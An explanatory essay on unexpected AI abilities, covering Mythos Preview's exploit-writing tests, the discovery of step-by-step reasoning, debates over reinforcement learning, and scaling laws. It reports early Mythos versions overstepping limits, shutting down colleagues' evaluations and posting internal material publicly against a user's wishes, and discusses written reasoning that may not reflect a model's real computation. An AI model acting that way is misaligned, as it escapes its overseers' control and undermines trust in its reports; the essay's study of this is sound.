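According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Mythos Preview and its safety testing, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, sorted into 50 categories, and makes five attempts from each category, 250 in total. (If these are the attempts that produced the 181 exploits, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.) The test environment leaves out the browser's sandbox (a barrier that limits the damage a successful attack can do) and other defences, so a success in the test is not a successful attack on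 an ordinary user's browser.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which the model judged most promising even when it started from a different category. When Anthropic removed those two and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. The 181 figure therefore mostly measures how reliably the model can carry out an exploit from start to finish.

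Removing the two flaws also had a surprising effect on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did better without them. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that Sonnet had also recognised the two flaws as the most promising but could not finish exploiting them. Without that distraction, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly and had more success, so the original test alone had understated what it could do.

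The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks bigger in some of the four comparisons below than in others. For the third, Anthropic ran the models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-level scale. The fourth comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
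| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at the highest level of severity | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |

The gain is moderate in the first and last rows, where models get credit for easier tasks or partial progress, and very large where only complete success on a hard task counts. Progress would have looked steady to someone who followed only the first test and sudden to someone who followed only the second.

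Because Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's existing security tests, Carlini and colleagues also had it search real programs for flaws that nobody knew about. The model could not have memorized these flaws from its training text, though it could still have learned general methods from the many articles that security researchers publish. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

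### Outside tests and the dispute over flaw-finding

Testers outside Anthropic confirmed much of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

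The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, of computers that control industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading too much into this failure, because the model got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones. Its performance was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The institute later reported that the version of Mythos Preview available to Anthropic's partners had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

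*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most thorough independent review of the public evidence. It combines about 15 security benchmarks into a single index that mostly reflects how well models write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. By the central estimate, the trend would have reached the same level in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

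Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces much of this disagreement to differences in what people were comparing. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others came from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, leaving no room for a difference to show. On newer and harder benchmarks, the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was clearly ahead. (Anthropic's next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, followed in June 2026 and was modestly better again.)

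Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose sharply, to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April 2026 and about 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to run the model on their software. If companies had spent as much searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

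Two pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to the startup AISLE, even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw that someone else has already located may be far easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview was also tested on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems in a more advanced way than the earlier tools had.

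Epoch AI takes the curl result to mean that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left for any model to find. Either way, the result weakens the argument from old bugs. Finding a flaw that human reviewers and conventional testing tools have missed for 27 years is impressive, but the flaw's age does not show that Opus 4.6 would have missed it too. Opus 4.6 had itself found the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview later exploited.

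Mythos Preview did have practical advantages in this area. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that few of its reports were false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Having few false alarms saves human reviewers time, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors would have on the same budget.

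### Is skill at hacking a surprise in a model that is good at code?

Carrying out cyberattacks is not a very surprising kind of ability for a model to have. Amodei had named it as a possible hidden ability in 2023, and the AI Security Institute had been testing for it since that year. Carlini and colleagues observe that the same improvements make a model better at both fixing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Writing software and breaking it are closely connected, and according to Nolfi, such skills are the most likely to appear.

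The claim that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills is also hard to assess. Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it dealt with security. Even if Anthropic never deliberately taught the model to write exploits, the model could have practised many of the steps involved while learning to find and repair ordinary bugs.

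Developers had more reason to be surprised by the speed. Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at developing exploits on its own, and the next model did so routinely. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 months is a rough measure of how far this departed from expectations. Part of the departure was probably not specific to security. Anthropic's index of its models' overall ability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the company divides the two periods. The index is imprecise at this level because few benchmarks are hard enough to challenge the model.

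Amodei's 2023 worry therefore only partly came true. Anthropic produced a model that was very good at cyberattacks, and says it didn't set out to. But the company was testing for this ability, so it found out before releasing the model and restricted access as a result.

Anthropic's tests missed a different problem. Because the model had shown signs during training that it would be unusually capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before staff could use it widely, and the model passed. Over the following weeks, staff saw early versions take reckless actions to complete their tasks. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation, shut down all the similar evaluations colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving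 early versions.

Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, and writes that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". Its automated tests were poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. Bing's chatbot had also misbehaved mainly in long conversations. When Anthropic measured the model's tendencies separately from its abilities, even the early versions seemed safer than Opus 4.6. But they were more dangerous in practice because they could do more, and because staff trusted them with more access and watched them less closely.

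### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Each of the better-documented cases shows that a particular model could do a particular thing. They cannot be combined into an estimate of how often models have unexpected abilities, because nobody knows how many abilities people have looked for without finding them. A company has little reason to announce that its new model can do only what everyone expected. The list of Veo 3's tasks has the same problem on a small scale. The lowest success rate among the 62 tasks is one video in 12, and the tasks it failed, such as tying a knot or finding a word in a grid of letters, are in a separate list. Dividing the successes by 62 would therefore not show how well Veo 3 would do on a new task.

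The published cases could overstate how common surprises are, but they could also be a small fraction of the total. A company may keep an unexpected ability quiet for commercial or security reasons, and a user who discovers one may never tell anybody.

Hindsight adds a further distortion. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. They point out that the lower figure makes sense only in retrospect, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Similarly, in the story of GPT-3 and the websites, we know about the one user whose experiment worked, but not how many others had tried something that failed.

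Most of these reports also come from people with an interest in the outcome. A striking ability is good publicity for the company that built the model, and people can use it to support different arguments. Amodei cited GPT-3's programming in one conversation as evidence that larger models would become very good at reasoning, and elsewhere as a warning about what companies might release without knowing it. Outsiders could not check most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in April 2026, because software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their findings. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a document's contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had the same document in April.

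In the first weeks that Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview, several people reported that it had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each report and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first appeared, or different in nature. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company notes that it followed up only positive claims. It would therefore have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed.

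## Step-by-step prompting and the late discovery of reasoning

Developers at first overlooked GPT-3's ability to work through a problem in steps. In 2020 the model failed at most multiplication when people asked it for the answer directly, but players of a text game found that it could solve such problems if it wrote out the working first. Academic researchers measured the effect in 2022, and since 2024 companies have trained models to write out their reasoning without being told to.

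### Players of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. Its "Dragon" mode ran on GPT-3. The writer Gwern records in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) that in July 2020, players and other early users discovered that when GPT-3 failed at a sum, they could get the right answer by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character solved it step by step. Nobody had predicted this before the model's release.

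Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists some of the original evidence. In one thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, players got GPT-3 to reason by talking to a fictional wolf called Holo. In another, a player did arithmetic with a character from the romance game Katawa Shoujo. Two tweets on the subject date from 17 July 2020. Reisner's Atlantic article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning* covered the story in April 2026.

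The method was unreliable in these early reports. One AI Dungeon user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by breaking the job into smaller ones and running them in separate sessions. The user almost quit several times before finding prompts that worked, and GPT-3 still struggled with large sums. One reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled reply. Another warned that the examples people shared most would tend to be those in which the human's prompts had supplied much of the solution. To answer that objection, someone had to choose one prompt in advance and score it on many problems.

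### Solved examples that show the working

The idea of having a model write intermediate steps is older than GPT-3. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2017 project by Ling and others, who trained a model to write out solutions to maths problems. In 2021, *Show Your Work* (Maxwell Nye and colleagues) applied it to computer programs. Models predicted a program's output more accurately when they first wrote the intermediate results line by line on a "scratchpad". The 2017 and 2021 projects relied mainly on training models to write the steps, whereas the AI Dungeon players had found that GPT-3 could do it without further training.

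Wei and colleagues at Google tested this systematically in a paper that first appeared in January 2022. They put eight solved maths problems in a prompt, either with only the answers or with the working as well. In one problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer-only version gives just the total, 11, while the other first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

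The model then got a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary examples, but after the examples that showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Researchers call this method chain-of-thought prompting.

Step-by-step prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. On problems that needed only one step, it made little difference or slightly lowered scores. The gain appeared only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. A developer who tried the method on a small model would therefore have had good reason to drop it.

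Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from Google's LaMDA model to check whether the reasoning was sound. In 48 the steps were correct, and in the other two the model had reached the right number by coincidence. They also read 50 wrong answers, and in 46% the reasoning was nearly right, apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step. They concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

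### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they gave the model its own text back, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the first number it produced as its answer. Most of their tests used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives that model's scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

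| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The sentence improved the model's accuracy far more than eight solved examples that left out the working. It was the same for every problem and contained no information about any of them, so the human could not have been supplying the solution. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

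Accuracy still depended on the wording. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while "First," gave 77.3%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better wordings automatically. A later computer search found one that gave 82.0%.

Some of the gains did not come from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score 50%, so the lower figure suggests that the model often wasn't answering yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any steps, and the gain disappeared. The same change raised the MultiArith score without steps to only 22.7%, so the improvement there was real. On a test of everyday common sense,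 the added sentence slightly lowered the score.

### Who discovered it

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates step-by-step prompting to 2022, while Gwern regards the academic papers as rediscoveries of what players already knew. The players have the better claim to discovering the ability, but the academic teams showed how much the technique helped, on which tasks and models, and which simpler explanations failed.

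In early 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect across a range of tasks. Kojima and colleagues, who credit them, later found that the prompt scored 72.2% on MultiArith. A very effective prompt had been public for over a year before anyone reported how well it worked.

Kojima and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-3 for that figure, but they found that the original 2020 model also improved greatly when it wrote out steps. The original model therefore had the ability from the start. The first large academic test came 18 months after the players' discovery, and Bowman later drew a policy lesson from that delay.

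### Why writing the steps helps

A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, however hard the question is. If it has to give the number of apples immediately, it must do the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. Writing 30 tokens of working first gives it 30 more passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. Gwern describes the text as a working memory for a network that has no other way to store intermediate results.

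Breaking a problem up also makes each piece easier, and small improvements in the pieces add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance of getting all n steps right is

pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time. With 99% accuracy on each step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Gwern suggests that small models gained so little from step-by-step prompting because they also made too many mistakes on each step for the working to help.

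Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone improved answers. They prompted models to write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did no better than when they answered immediately. Writing the working after the answer didn't help either, which rules out the idea that the examples merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge. What the model wrote before answering had to contain something useful. However, a 2024 study by researchers at New York University, described in Quanta Magazine, found that dots could work in place of readable steps. The difference may lie in training, since Wei and colleagues used existing models that had no practice at calculating while writing dots.

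GPT-3 could reason in steps, and this helped it a lot, but it did not tend to do so unprompted. It usually followed a question with just an answer. Gwern guesses that this is because people seldom show their working in ordinary text, and GPT-3 had learned to continue text in the ordinary way.

The standard design fixes the amount of calculation per token, but developers can change this. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. A network with recurrent depth can run part of its calculation several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more work on a hard problem without leaving more text for people to read.

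### Models trained to reason at length

Once researchers knew that step-by-step answers were better, developers began to train models on them. According to Gwern, it was standard practice by 2023 to train models on step-by-step text that other models had written. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of what companies now call reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before each answer without a special prompt.

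In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained such models. It used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the training program makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

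*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers and for following a set format, but not for the reasoning itself. The model still learned to check its own work and reconsider its approach. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, when the model seemed to develop a habit of reflecting on what it had written. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning.

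*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that these behaviours "arise spontaneously". This is true in that DeepSeek did not program them or reward them separately, but it did choose problems on which careful working helps, and it let the model write at length. Later studies also found backtracking and self-checking in pretrained models without this training. DeepSeek's result was less of a surprise than the one in AI Dungeon, because by 2025 developers were deliberately looking for longer and better reasoning, even if they did not specify how the model should do it.

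### Does the training create reasoning or bring it out?

This kind of training makes a model much more likely to solve a maths problem on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model new ways to reason or makes it use skills it learned in pretraining more reliably. If the second view is right, much of a reasoning model's skill was a latent capability that developers could in principle have found before the extra training.

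Both sides count a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, as Google DeepMind did for Veo 3's mazes with ten attempts, and call the resulting score pass@k. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The formula is applied to each problem and then averaged.

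An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. After training, it solves six of them half the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%. But with 100 attempts, the pretrained model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving each problem, while the trained model's pass@100 cannot exceed 60%. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

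*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found a pattern like this in real models. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training often raised pass@1 but did not extend the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This would be expected if training mostly makes the model more likely to give solutions that the pretrained model already produced occasionally. One possible reason is that a model earns no reward on problems it never solves, so it cannot learn from them.

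Other researchers argue that this limit is not fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a model can learn to solve problems it could not solve before if developers change the order of its training. A curriculum generally starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and works up to harder ones, so that the model always has some successes to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points to several studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training, and argues that a model can combine short steps it could already manage into long solutions it never produced before.

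The formula pⁿ shows how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about six times in a million, so a researcher who gave it a few hundred attempts would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training on easier problems raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would solve the whole problem 60% of the time. The two sides could disagree about whether the model had gained a new ability or had only become better at ten old ones.

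Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow when deciding whether a model could already solve a problem. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost any solution. Pass@k is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is of almost no use to someone who will try once or a dozen times.

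Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a more direct approach by changing individual tokens. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and a copy they had trained with reinforcement learning. They tested on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

If training only made the model produce already likely solutions more often, changing how it samples tokens should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that in effect raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This helped a little on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent improvement on AIME, at least with their limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

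They then ran both models side by side, using the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed and the pretrained model's everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

| How the answer was written | Solved on one attempt | Share of the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Pretrained model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
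| Pretrained model, with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, recovered about a third of the gain. As with "Let's think step by step" four years earlier, a short opening with no information about the problem improved the answers. The rest of the gain depended on choices later in the answer. The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the pretrained one, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not give the same benefit.

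This partly supports the "bring out" side. The pretrained model wrote 96% of the text in answers nearly as good as the trained model's, so it could carry out most of the steps. But it needed help choosing what to do at a few turning points. When Zhang and colleagues had it use its own first choice at those points, it solved only 14.74% of the problems. Training had therefore added something the pretrained model could not supply itself, though it amounted to few tokens.

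With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which again suggests that training had made the model's attempts somewhat less varied. Luck inflates both figures, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

These are small models, and their results may not carry over to the much larger systems that companies now train with far more reinforcement learning. Pretrained models have also changed. Qwen3-4B-Base is far smaller than the models in which Wei and colleagues saw any benefit from written steps, yet its written working on AIME problems averages over 3,000 tokens. If its pretraining text included solutions written by other models, as has been common since 2023, then developers had already trained in some of what reinforcement learning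 brings out.

### Are the written steps the real ones?

Researchers have found reasons to doubt that the working a model writes out produces its answer. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of reasoning models that anyone can download, in which between 30% and 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely lowered the scores. In another 2025 experiment, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Kambhampati compares the text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

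The reward used in training depends on the answer, so a model can earn it with written reasoning that is incomplete or irrelevant. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this partly by giving a second model the reasoning without the question and checking whether it reaches the same answer as when it sees both. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning checkable or to make the answer depend on it.

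Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism, and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He says that a well-known set of negative results from Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in geometry, so it is no longer plausible that such models only imitate the look of reasoning and cannot reach hard results.

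That success shows what the model can do, but not whether its text accurately records how it did it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, written steps helped only when they came before the answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changing a few words led to different results, so the text as a whole clearly affects the model's answer. But some of the steps may be padding, and the network may do important computation that doesn't appear in the text. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how accurate the text is for the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. For the geometry proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

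## Smooth progress overall, sudden jumps on single tasks

Developers are much better at forecasting how well a language model will predict text than at forecasting what it will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue that this combination gives companies good reason to build ever larger models and leaves them unable to anticipate the consequences. The paper, which Anthropic published in February 2022, takes its examples of sudden progress from other laboratories and adds a few experiments on Anthropic's own models.

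### How loss falls as compute grows

The forecasts come from scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that simple formulas described their loss closely. For training compute, the formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)ᵅ

L is the loss on text held back from training. C is the compute in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, whose value depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. The exponent α, about 0.05, sets how fast the loss falls. The formula assumes the developer has plenty of data and chooses the best model size for the compute available.

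The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with 1 petaflop-day of compute, 2.37 with 10, and 2.11 with 100. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% whatever the starting amount of compute. A loss of 2.66 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 7%, and a loss of 2.37 to about 9%. Progress is therefore steady, but halving the loss would take about a million times more compute.

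Similar formulas relate loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, as long as the developer has enough data.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain these formulas. They knew the trend could not continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and estimated that it would break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant, a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below. The exponent also varies between training setups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

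Kaplan and colleagues also warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide changes in what models can do, just as economic growth figures do not show which technologies produced the growth. Five of the paper's ten authors later worked on the Anthropic paper, which develops this idea.

### The four features

Ganguli and colleagues attribute four features to large generative models. First, their general performance improves smoothly with scale, in that loss falls predictably and results on many tasks tend, on average, to improve with it. Second, performance on some specific tasks improves abruptly. Third, their inputs are open-ended, so an area of competence can stay unknown until somebody asks about it. Fourth, their outputs are also open-ended, so the response is hard to predict even for a given question.

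The paper uses the same weather comparison as Amodei, one of its authors, to explain how smooth and abrupt improvement can coexist. The weather on single days varies much more than seasonal averages do.

A model can learn a new skill with almost no change in its average loss, so someone watching only the loss could easily miss it. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a model guesses blindly among 1,000 possible answers, which gives it a loss of 6.9 on those tokens. If it learned to add perfectly, its average loss would fall by only 0.000007. By comparison, increasing training compute from 1 to 10 petaflop-days lowers the loss by 0.29.

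The weather comparison explains how a jump could go unseen, but not why one would happen. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why jumps occur. Weather also varies in both directions from day to day, whereas the jumps they describe only go up as models grow.

Open-ended outputs reflect a model's tendencies more than its abilities. In the paper's example, the researchers asked an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems instead, got the details wrong, and gave misleading answers when they asked whether it was sure.

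They also measured how often models of different sizes produced rude or disrespectful text, using 25 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. This toxicity rose smoothly with size. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind had also found that larger models were more likely to answer a toxic prompt with toxic text, but were better at recognising toxic text.

### Three abilities that appeared suddenly

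The paper's clearest jump is in arithmetic. OpenAI tested all eight GPT-3 models on 2,000 random sums of each type, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. Ganguli and colleagues point out that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1% on three-digit addition. The score then rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

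The table lists these results alongside those for three other tasks from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In the "rotated word" task, the model has to restore a word such as "lyinevitab" to "inevitably". In the "reversed word" task, it has to restore a word such as "stcejbo" to "objects".

| Parameters | Three-digit addition | Two-digit addition | Rotated word | Reversed word |
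|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 0.24% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 11.9% | 21.9% | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 55.5% | 27.7% | 0.42% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 100% | 37.9% | 0.44% |

The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 of them. Some of the model's mistakes, such as not carrying a 1, also suggested that it was trying to calculate the sum.

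The second jump is in the scores of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. GPT-3 showed a similar but smaller rise.

For their third example, Ganguli and colleagues used Google models that write short computer programs from a description. The share of programs that solved the given problem barely rose as the models grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then went from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion.

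### How sudden were the jumps?

There are few data points in the size ranges where scores seem to jump. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues trained six sizes of Gopher, with nothing between 7.1 billion and 280 billion, a gap of nearly 40 times. If the 7.1-billion model also scored about 30% on MMLU, a steady gain of less than 6 points per doubling in size would be enough to reach 60% at 280 billion. That would still be faster progress than the smaller models had made, but it would not be a sudden jump.

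Jumps also aren't tied to a particular number of parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a different balance of model size and data than Gopher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, even though it is much smaller than Gopher. A developer who concluded from Gopher's results that models need hundreds of billions of parameters to do well on MMLU would have been wrong about Chinchilla.

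The programming jump depends partly on what the researchers counted. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had each Google model write 80 programs for every problem. They reported the share of problems that at least one program solved, which rose predictably with the logarithm of model size and reached about 60%. They also reported the share of all programs that worked, which rose less predictably, and this is the measure that Ganguli and colleagues used. (Critics have since argued that many other jumps also come from the choice of scoring rule.)

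Even the steadier measure rose unevenly. On 100 of the problems, the share solved by at least one program was 35% at 8 billion parameters, 48% at 68 billion and 63% at 137 billion. The last doubling added slightly more than the eightfold increase before it, though 100 problems is a small sample. Giving the largest model three solved examples in the prompt instead of none also raised its share of working programs from 10% to 17%, about as much as doubling the model's size had.

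The largest weakness is that Ganguli and colleagues chose the three cases after seeing the results. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, and someone who looks through that many curves for a steep one will probably find one. The GPT-3 results in the table climb steadily on rotated words and barely improve on reversed ones, so neither task would have been a good example of a jump. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that, in their experience, jumps occur "in only a minority of tasks" but are "not especially rare", and they call for a systematic study of how often jumps happen and whether anything gives warning of them.

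At 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 got more than half of two-digit additions right but only 8% of three-digit ones. A researcher who had followed the two-digit results could reasonably have expected three-digit addition to improve next, even without being able to say at what model size. None of the three cases includes a failed forecast made before training. They show that extending a flat curve would have given the wrong answer, but they don't show that every other method would have failed too.

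### Predicting who will reoffend

To show how open-ended inputs can conceal an ability, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which defendants would commit another crime. They do not think anyone should use language models for this, and they agree with critics who say machine learning in general is unsuitable for it. They chose the task because its harm is flagrant, which makes it a clear example of a kind of problem they expect to be subtler elsewhere.

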